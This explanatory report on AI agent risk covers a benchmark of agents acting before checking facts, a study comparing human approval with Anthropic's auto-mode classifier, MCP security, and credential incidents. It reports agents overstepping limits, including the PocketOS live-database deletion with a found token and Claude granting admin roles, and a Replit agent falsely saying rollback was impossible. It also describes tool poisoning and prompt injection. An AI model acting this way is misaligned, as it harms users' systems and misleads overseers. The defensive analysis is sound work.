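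Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 656 invented cases in areas such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart-home control. In 86 of them, the agent only has to judge whether a proposed action should be allowed, blocked or deferred. In the other 570, it has to look up the facts itself. After investigating, it should take no action in 175 of these cases, one action in 131, and two or more connected actions in 264. A program, not a language model, checks the record of each run against the requirements. Lin and colleagues tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and one each from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. Each model ran both in a harness associated with its own family and in a shared one, and each of the ten resulting configurations attempted every case three times.

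Overall success ranged from 37.7% for GLM-5.2 in its own harness to 67.2% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The agents scored much higher, 78% to 98%, when they only had to judge an action. When they acted in the single-action cases, they did so before completing the required checks 37% to 67% of the time. When they completed the checks first, nine of the ten configurations got the action right at least 93% of the time. The agents could mostly carry out the action properly, but often didn't find out enough beforehand. In chains of connected actions, 12% to 80% of runs reached at least one action with a requirement still unmet, and a later action could then depend on the result.

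Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, each in its own harness, still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of these runs, although the missing record lowered their rate of action by 37 to 45 percentage points. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. When the requester claimed that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, the agents unexpectedly acted much less often, in only six to ten of the 43 cases.

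The test did not include Claude or GPT, so it cannot show how they would respond to a missing record. A premature action in the benchmark is also not always harmful, because an agent that skips a check may still do the right thing by chance. For example, a customer-service agent that refunds without checking could be correct for weeks if most requests are honest.

### What human approval catches

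If agents often act too early, a person who approves each action could in principle stop them. Anthropic tested how well people do this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do a coding job in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

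The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have reduced misses only from 116 to 110.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but it cannot be the main reason they approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even when they had seen few prompts. Many may never have read the commands closely. Ordinary users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of plans, which also suggests that people give single actions little scrutiny.

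Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the study. The testers were not working on their own code and faced no consequences for mistakes, so they had less reason to read a command carefully than an engineer whose company's database it would delete. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for auto mode to catch than real cases are. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude going too far, auto mode missed 17%. Some of those cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such actions, possibly including some that auto mode would miss.

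Another estimate comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The classifier's miss rate ranged from 7% to 17% across quite different sets of dangerous actions. Every rate was lower than the testers' 86%, though only the planted commands allow a direct comparison.

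Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

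This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have used it for safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged a hypothetical 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer.

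### The dispute over ceding control

Mitchell and co-authors (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people. Much of this section supports their argument. A person who checks each step can catch a false assumption before 90 further steps rest on it. That person may also know things that aren't in the agent's records, such as that a colleague is still using the folder the agent is about to delete, and this knowledge goes unused when the agent decides alone.

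A user who approves nearly every prompt without reading it has already handed most decisions to the agent, even without changing any setting. A good automated check can then do better than a tired reviewer. Anthropic's experiment is decent evidence for this, at least when the alternative is a person working through dozens of routine prompts on a task they don't much care about. It is not evidence that an automated check beats an expert who stops to examine one important change.

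The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Mitchell and co-authors' claim is most convincing when people actually exercise their control, and the case for auto mode depends on their having stopped. Neither argument supports letting an agent run unchecked. Users' readiness to reject plans suggests that people could review the plan and the few actions that would be hard to undo, while software checks the rest.

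### When longer runs cancel the benefit of better checks

In the formula for expected harm, H = N × a × c × e × m × s, a better check lowers m, the chance that nothing stops a wrong action. In the experiment, m was 86% for the testers and 11% for auto mode, a ratio of about 7.8. But auto mode also allows longer runs, which increase the number of actions each agent takes in a day (a). If the other factors stay the same, expected harm falls as long as a grows by a factor of less than about 7.8.

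The table uses these values of m with the invented figures from the first section: 1,000 agents, 1% of actions consequential and $5,000 of harm for each wrong one that gets through.

| Arrangement | Actions per agent per day (a) | Chance of error (e) | Chance nothing stops it (m) | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100 | 1% | 86% | $43,200 |
| Auto mode, same amount of work | 100 | 1% | 11% | $5,500 |
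| Auto mode, eight times the actions | 800 | 1% | 11% | $44,100 |
| Auto mode, four times the actions and twice the error rate | 400 | 2% | 11% | $44,100 |

The break-even point, at which extra actions bring expected harm back to its old level, depends heavily on the reviewer whom auto mode replaces. Someone who previously bypassed every check could take about nine times as many actions before reaching it, and a careful user who would stop half of all dangerous commands could take about 4.5 times as many. For a user who would stop 89%, any increase in actions would raise expected harm above its old level. These figures assume that auto mode catches real mistakes as often as it caught the planted commands. If it misses 17% of real mistakes, the break-even point relative to the testers drops from 7.8 times as many actions to about five.

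An increase of that size seems unlikely in ordinary use. If agents' actions grew by only about 25%, as pull requests did among auto mode's users, expected harm would still fall by 84%. But an agent that works overnight could plausibly take eight times as many actions as one that waits for somebody to approve each command. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses auto mode for research agents that run overnight and return finished code for review in the morning.

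Longer runs may also raise the error rate, e. A person who approves each step sees what the agent is doing and can correct its direction, even when the command itself is harmless. About a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's February study were of this kind. Without these corrections, a false assumption can last for the rest of the run. If the agent takes four times as many actions and each consequential one is twice as likely to be wrong, the number of wrong actions rises eightfold, enough to cancel the whole benefit of the better check.

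## How the Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside systems

The harm from a wrong action depends largely on which systems the agent can reach. Many agents now reach outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024. MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* by Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), who lead the project.

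### The problem MCP solves

A model can write a request for a tool, but separate software has to carry it out. Infosecurity Magazine explains that without a common standard, developers write custom code each time they connect an AI application to a database or an API (an interface that lets one program use another). Connecting ten applications to the same 20 services could require 200 pieces of custom code. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each application needs one client and each service needs one server, so 30 pieces of software are enough. The MCP documentation compares the standard to a USB-C port.

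A user can often give an agent access to a new service by adding a line of configuration, even if no one has checked the server behind it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the company has paid the stationery supplier's June invoice, and the agent has access to an MCP server for the accounting system. The Model Context Protocol architecture guide describes the steps, which in this case would run as follows:

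1. The application starts a client for each MCP server in its settings. If the accounting server runs on the user's own machine, the application starts that program too.
2. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, the inputs it accepts, and a description of what it does and when to use it. One tool might be called "find_invoice".
3. The application merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model.
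4. The model picks "find_invoice" from its description and writes a call with the supplier's name and the month.
5. The application intercepts the call, applies any approval rule and passes the call to the accounting server.
6. The server looks up the invoice, using a credential that the accounting system accepts.
7. The server returns the result, and the application adds it to the model's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

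The model never needs access to the credential. Almost all its information about the server comes from the descriptions the server's author wrote.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the messages between applications and servers, but leaves most safety decisions to the application. An early version of the specification makes the application responsible for consent, permissions and security policies. Two applications can therefore connect to the same server, and one may ask the user to approve every payment while the other makes payments without asking.

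### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's computer and typically serves a single client. Unless restricted, it has the same file access as the user who started it, and it often authenticates with a long-lived key stored in a settings file. A remote server runs on the provider's machines and serves many clients over the web.

For remote servers, the project recommends OAuth, a standard for delegated authorisation that many websites use to let one service access another. The user logs in on the service's own page, so the application never learns the password. The user then approves a set of permissions, and the application receives a token that covers only those. The user can usually cancel the token later. How much this protects the user depends on how narrow the permissions are.

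Companies can also make these choices for their staff. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how an administrator can authorise a server once, and employees in the right groups find it connected when they first log in. Another feature, still a research preview, connects Claude to servers inside a company's private network without exposing them to the public internet. Authorising servers centrally gives the company control over access, but an employee's agent may gain tools that the employee never chose and may not know about.

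### The current specification and long-running tasks

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Since then the project has added only betas of two extra features, one for distributing skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) and one for events.

In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the client and server opened with a handshake and then kept a session, which usually tied the client to one copy of the server. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) removed the handshake and the session in July. Each request now carries everything needed to process it, so any copy of the server can answer, and providers can add capacity more easily as the number of agents grows.

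A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier to pass back later. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes describe this as often more powerful than hidden session data, because the model can carry identifiers from one tool to another. But the model can also pass the wrong identifier, and the server can check only that the basket belongs to the user, not that it is the one the user meant. Claude made a similar mistake in Anthropic's internal incident, when it picked the wrong computing job.

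The July version also changes how a server requests user input partway through a call. If a tool is about to delete three files, the server can return a request for confirmation, and the application resends the call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this for queries that would delete data. These requests can catch an agent's mistake, but they don't protect against a malicious server because they appear only if the server's author included them.

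Jobs that take too long for an immediate answer can use an extension called Tasks. The server replies to the tool call with an identifier for the job, and the application uses it to check progress, send further input or cancel. The application declares that it supports Tasks, but the server decides which calls become tasks. Tasks began as an experimental part of the main specification in November 2025. The July revision moved it into a separate extension. According to the proposal for the move, it is expected to return to the main specification once it is stable and widely used.

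MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra said in a September 2026 talk that Tasks could cover work lasting minutes, weeks or months, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. The server may pass the work to another agent. The user's application may then ask for approval only of the call that starts the task, while the server's operator decides what checks apply to everything the second agent does. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog records that the project removed the command for listing tasks because, without sessions, it could not safely restrict the list to the right user. An application that loses a task's identifier therefore has no standard way to find the task and cancel it.

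Other changes tighten security. Applications must now check which login service sent an authorisation response and must not reuse one service's client credentials with another. This matters more for MCP than for most software, because one application may connect to dozens of servers run by strangers. Requests sent over the web must also name the tool in a header, so that a company's gateway can, for example, block a payment tool without reading the rest of the message.

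### Descriptions and results that steer the model

An application places tool descriptions in the same context as the user's instructions, and a language model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, identifies this as a weakness that attackers exploit through "tool poisoning". For example, an attacker who writes a weather tool could state in its description that the agent must first read a password file and put the contents in the "location" field. The model may read this instruction even if the user never asks about the weather, because many applications load every description at the start.

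Tool results can also carry malicious instructions, even when the server is trustworthy. A server that fetches email returns whatever strangers have sent, including prompt injections. Removing malicious servers would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Ox Security, which sells security products, tested how one approval could extend to later requests. A malicious server first requested access to a harmless file through Claude Code, and the user granted an "always-allow" permission. The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and keys, and got it without another permission prompt. According to Ox's summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic replied that always-allow is documented to work this way and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. The test used Claude Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A newer model might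 have refused the second request, but the permission would still have allowed it.

### Broad credentials and unplanned combinations

A server's credential normally has to cover everything its tools can do. If an accounting server can both look up invoices and pay them, even a question about an invoice goes through a program that can pay it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* begins with a related danger, the "confused deputy", in which an attacker gets a program to use its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf.

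These credentials can give access to some of a company's most sensitive systems. At Corelight, a network security company, the MCP servers on one administrator's workstation could reach 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*.

Even narrow credentials can be dangerous in combination. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of asking ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting, which may lead it to check a calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and read documents in Google Drive. If the agent could also send email, someone outside the company could send a message with hidden instructions to find a confidential document and forward it. The agent would be using the email and Drive tools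 as their owners allowed, but none of them agreed to let outsiders request documents.

MCP's early specification keeps the connection to each server separate, so one server cannot directly read another's messages. But the application combines the servers' results in one context, and the model can copy information from one server's result into a call to another. Reviewing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, because an agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs, before counting longer chains.

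### Server code that changes after approval

A user approves an MCP server as it exists at the time, but the operator of a remote server can later change its code without the user installing anything. The server can also add or rewrite tools and notify the application, which then fetches the new list. Developers who want users to approve such changes have to build that step into the application.

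Someone else could sometimes take over a server's address. Ox Security studied 15,465 servers in three public registries and found 5,095 distinct hostnames, the names that direct an application to a remote server. More than 2% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere, and some were available to buy. A buyer could impersonate the old server to any application that still had the old hostname in its settings.

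The usual precaution for a local server is to "pin" it by naming one exact version in the configuration. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that this had not worked at Corelight. One pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages it needs to run) in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of the 69 packages it used, 23 changed version, including its cryptography library and the MCP software itself.

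The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. The configuration fixed the server's own version, but the launcher ignored the project's lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it installed whatever compatible dependency versions the public package index offered at the time. The coding assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored build, but the store still held 19 separate builds of the same release.

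James Lagermann of Corelight found ordinary updates rather than an attack, but any malicious code in those packages would have run with the server's access. A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it, and frequent rebuilding makes a server more likely to download one in that time. In June 2026, a self-spreading program on the Python Package Index infected packages with MCP-related names and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

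Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that 23 of them, if installed as recommended, would fetch dependencies, some at every launch and others at each installation. The 35 servers came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so the proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general.

Corelight froze the dependencies of five servers by installing them from complete lock files and turning off update checks. It then started the servers 457 times over two weeks, and the packages never changed. But frozen software misses security fixes. In one frozen server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Somebody therefore has to check for vulnerabilities and approve updates, as Lagermann does nightly for the servers he maintains.

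### A count of 177,436 public tools

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute measured how quickly public MCP tools had spread. He searched the code-hosting site GitHub and Smithery, a large registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. After he removed duplicates, unpopular projects and entries that were not servers, 19,388 remained, with a total of 177,436 tools. He then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by what they do. He estimated use from monthly downloads on the main public package indexes for JavaScript and Python.

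| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The rise in action tools reflects what people install more than what developers publish. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools published over the period. A few popular servers that control browsers or whole computers account for much of the growth in downloads. Among servers from registered companies, the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects alone do not explain the rise. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning checked samples of Claude's labels and agreed with 81% of them.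 Errors at that rate could shift the percentages but are unlikely to have produced such a large trend.

General-purpose tools work in open-ended environments, such as the web or a computer's desktop, while a narrow tool might only read one company's sales records. The evidence on general-purpose tools is weaker, because human checkers agreed with Claude's label for only 72% of servers and the rise from 41% to 50% is modest. The more useful finding is that 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that could change things as well as read them.

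The number of payment-capable servers grew about 34-fold and public tools as a whole grew about 36-fold in the same period, so payment tools seem to have spread at roughly the same rate as other tools. The server count includes any server with at least one payment tool, whether or not anyone has used it to move money. Stein also found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less serious tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

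The measured increase in AI assistance is probably an underestimate, because Stein could detect AI use only where it was labelled, such as in a note in the project's history that Claude Code helped write a change. But one such label was enough to count a server as "AI-assisted", so the category includes servers that people mostly wrote themselves. The trend suggests that programmers' time is becoming less of a limit on how many new tools agents can get.

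### Why downloads are not calls

Download counts measure how often people and automated systems install a server, but not whether or how often agents use it. A programmer might install a server once and have an agent call it 10,000 times, while an automated test system might install the same server every night and never call it.

Stein's method also distorts the results because he had download counts for whole servers, not individual tools, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a browser server with 20 action tools and two reading tools would add 20 to the action count and two to the perception count, even if the agent only read web pages. The 65% figure therefore shows that people increasingly install servers on which agents can act, but not that 65% of agents' tool calls change anything.

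He could also match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth. Remote servers often need no download, and neither do the ready-made connectors in Claude and ChatGPT, so the sample leans towards programmers. Software and IT tools accounted for about 90% of downloads but 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, which also counts remote servers.

Companies' private tools don't appear in public repositories. Uber runs about 60,000 agent tasks a week on MCP and has more than 10,000 internal services, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. Private tools also likely give agents the most serious access, since a bank, for example, has little reason to publish the tool that operates its payment system. Stein therefore treats his results as a lower bound on what agents can do. If agents start writing their own tools as they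 need them, even more tools will be missing from public counts.

### Growth during 2026

More recent figures from the MCP project cover downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025, a nearly eightfold increase.

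Most of the growth in downloads seems to have come after the spring. In April, the Agentic AI Foundation was still citing 110 million a month. On 28 July, Anthropic reported over 400 million and the MCP project reported close to 500 million. Not all of these totals are comparable, because the project's July figure covered the SDKs for four programming languages and its November chart covered a different set of five.

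SDK downloads are an even more indirect measure of agent activity than server downloads. The SDK was one of the 69 packages in Corelight's server, so rebuilding that server could download the SDK again without adding any agents or tools. An eightfold rise in downloads therefore doesn't imply eight times as many agents.

Counts of calls are better evidence, but companies publish few of them. ITmedia reported from Soria Parra's talk that Claude made over 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's July announcement gives no number of calls, so this figure rests on the Japanese report. The figure also counts reading a calendar the same as sending a payment.

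The Agentic AI Foundation reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were 98 times January's level and had more than doubled in the last month. It gives no absolute numbers, and January's level may have been very low because OpenAI was still expanding support for connected tools. The foundation exists partly to promote MCP, but its figures are consistent with other signs of real use. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, agents now make nearly 20% of interactive queries each month.

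### Reaching the same systems without MCP

An agent can reach outside systems without MCP. With a shell, it can run the same command-line programs as its user, and with a browser, it can use any website where the user is logged in. Developers can also connect an agent directly to an API, as they did before MCP existed. Perplexity, an AI search company, said in March 2026 that it was moving away from the protocol internally.

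One drawback of MCP is that tool descriptions take up space in the model's context. Soria Parra recommends loading them only when the agent needs them, according to AI Engineer's automated summary of another of his talks. He also treats MCP as one of several ways to connect an agent, alongside skills and the command line or direct control of a computer. He expects the best agents to use them all.

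Growth in MCP therefore doesn't always mean growth in tool reach. Some new MCP servers replace custom connections that already gave an agent the same access. Others give agents access they would not otherwise have had, because nobody would have written a custom connection. Neither Stein's data nor the SDK download counts can distinguish between the two.

Abandoning MCP removes some of its risks, such as hostile tool descriptions and changes to other people's servers. A direct connection that a company's own engineers wrote and maintain can be safer for a sensitive system. But a shell or browser is harder to control because its permissions are less specific. An administrator can allow an MCP tool that reads invoices and block the one that pays them. If the administrator removes both tools but leaves the agent a browser logged in to the accounting system, the agent can still read and pay invoices.

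## When access to databases, cloud accounts and build pipelines exceeds the task

A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a booking system usually expects it to read some code and query a test database. But a key stored on the programmer's machine may also let it delete the live database. Least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, is to give a user or program only the access its task needs. Companies often break this rule because a broad credential is quicker to set up and will also work for later tasks.

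An AI agent with more access than its task requires can do particular damage in databases, cloud accounts (through which a company rents servers and storage) and continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) pipelines. These pipelines automatically test a company's code and release it to users.

| System | What an agent usually needs | What its credential often allows | Worst single action |
|---|---|---|---|
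| Database | To read some records, or change the structure of a test copy | Reading, changing and deleting everything, including live data | Deleting the live data along with its backups, or leaking it |
| Cloud account | To check logs, or update one service | Creating and deleting any server, and granting access to other people | Destroying or reconfiguring infrastructure that many services rely on |
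| CI/CD pipeline | To read code, run tests and propose a change | Publishing a release in the company's name | Releasing altered code to every user |

The most damage an agent can do depends on its credentials rather than its task. An agent that only has to count last month's bookings, but holds a key that can delete tables, could do as much damage as one reorganising the whole database, though it is less likely to.

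### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, followed with its own (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). From these two accounts, the sequence was:

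1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a login problem that Crane does not describe further.
3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk.
4. To do that it needed a token for Railway's API. It searched the machine and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's company had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services.
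5. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database, and the backups that PocketOS knew about were stored on the same volume. Everything disappeared in nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. Crane calls this answer a confession, but it is better treated as a plausible reconstruction, because the model wrote it afterwards and it is not a log of what produced the request. Still, a wrong guess about the volume fits the events.

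On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and staff at the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment processor was still billing them.

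### Disputed details of the PocketOS case

News reports differ on what the agent's instructions were. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote that the agent ignored an instruction not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. The rule the agent quoted to Crane is narrower. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk through Railway's API is not a git command. Crane adds that PocketOS had its own safety rules for the project, but he doesn't reproduce them.

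So the case is weaker evidence of a model disobeying a clear order than the headlines suggested. It is good evidence for Crane's own point that text in a prompt is advice and cannot enforce anything. The git rule covered only one way of destroying work, and the agent came across one it didn't cover. OpenAI also calls instructions alone a weak defence.

People also disagree about whether PocketOS gave the agent access to its live systems. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to grant that access. Information Age reported that Crane answered critics who said much the same with "Didn't give it access, it found it". Both descriptions are fair, because nobody assigned the token to the agent, but somebody had left it in a file that the agent could read. In the terms of OpenAI's guide, the live database had been on the agent's reachable surface all along,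 though nobody had decided to put it there.

Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that every one is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab says that they can be limited to one workspace, project or environment. The token in this case had the widest scope, covering the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice of scope obvious.

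The two men are partly talking about different restrictions. Abdelwahab's project tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit which operations it can perform. A token confined to staging could not have touched the live volume. But a token for managing the web addresses of live services would need access to the live environment. If Crane is right that Railway did not restrict tokens by operation, that token could still have deleted the volume.

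Railway recovered the data, and Crane posted the news on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. However, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary, records "significant data loss", as do articles based on Crane's first post.

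The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than it first seemed. But the off-site copy did not help the rental companies that Saturday, because more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Vanlightly recounts a better-known case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

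### Two actions in Anthropic's cloud accounts

Cloud credentials can give an agent access to machines as well as the data on them. Two of the internal incidents that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default involved the company's own cloud systems. The auto mode classifier blocked both actions before they ran.

In one long-running session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, each a small group of programs that a computing cluster manages as one unit. It had also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs running on hundreds of expensive chips called GPUs. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for, so readers can't tell whether Claude went beyond a request to tidy up or misunderstood a different request.

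In the other incident, the user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role that grants full administrative control over the cloud account. Even after the session ended, someone who only needed to look at invoices would have been able to delete any server in the account. They might not have known this until they, or someone who had stolen their password, tried it. If the cloud platform would have accepted the request, Claude's own credential was already as powerful as an administrator's, because anyone who can assign that role can assign it to themselves.

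Anthropic published these examples while promoting the classifier, and it gives no figure for how often such incidents occur. The examples are still credible because they reflect badly on Claude about as much as they reflect well on auto mode.

### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

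Cloud engineers often describe a whole environment in a template so that they can delete it and build a fresh one. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, identifies Kiro's action as this kind of rebuild. Rebuilding is a routine way to clear a fault in a test environment, but in production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon published a rebuttal on the day the article appeared. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was in mainland China. Amazon called the event brief but did not say how long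 it lasted.

Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon's rebuttal disputes the cause and importance of the December outage but does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Its account of the access problem largely matches the Financial Times's. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which also draws on the Financial Times, reports that Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions, and because those went beyond the intended limits, the change did not trigger the usual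 sign-off by several people.

### Build pipelines that read strangers' text

Busy open-source projects get more bug reports and proposed changes than their maintainers can sort. A language model can sort them, but it then reads text from anyone with an account, and some of that text may contain a prompt injection. The worst an attacker can do is cause a wrong label if the agent can only label bug reports. But if the agent can also reach the credentials for releasing software, the attacker could use it to get malicious code onto many users' computers, because many people install updates without checking them.

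The risk comes from combining exposure to outside text with a path to a valuable credential. A stranger cannot send instructions to a release program that reads no outside text, and can steal nothing worthwhile through a sorting agent with no path to such a credential.

Cline, which makes a popular open-source coding agent, accidentally connected its release credentials to a workflow that handled incoming reports. It set up this Claude-powered workflow on 21 December 2025 to sort the reports, according to the company's post-mortem, which the link blog skybrian (2026) quotes. A separate nightly job held the release credentials, but the two jobs shared part of the build system. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI*, an unknown attacker reportedly used a prompt injection in the sorting workflow, and then this shared part, to obtain publishing credentials.

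According to a timeline from the security company Snyk, the researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline fixed the workflow within 30 minutes. The next day Cline said it had replaced its credentials, and the day after that it replaced them again because somebody had reported that the old ones might still work. One of the old credentials did still work, and on 17 February somebody used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages.

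The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. Its only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the package delivered no malicious code. The public advisory, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), nevertheless classifies the package as malicious code, which seems right because it put an agent on people's computers without asking them. Anyone with the same token could have published a password stealer just as easily.

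Datadog, which makes monitoring and security software, fared better later that month when an autonomous agent was attacking open-source projects. The agent claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5, and one of its methods was a prompt injection aimed at a Claude-based workflow. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* credits three precautions with stopping the attack. The tokens had minimal permissions, the exposed workflows held no critical secrets, and rules on the main copy of the code kept unreviewed changes out, so the defence did not depend on the model recognising the injection.

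OpenAI's guide recommends a similar arrangement for a company's private code. In its example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, but a file in the project contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and draft a change, but it cannot merge the change into the main copy or release it. The agent might still follow the planted instructions and propose a harmful change, but the proposal waits for review, and separate rules on packages and code should block the unsafe parts.

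### How other limits would have changed the outcomes

Least privilege is one of several ways to limit the damage an agent can do. Others include credentials that expire, deletions that can be reversed and actions that require a second decision.

| Limit | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A token that could only manage web addresses would have deleted nothing | A role without the right to delete live environments would have blocked the plan | A sorting workflow cut off from the release job would not have led to its credentials |
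| Short-lived credentials | The agent would probably have found an expired token | No change, since the engineer's access was current | The stolen token would probably have expired before anyone used it |
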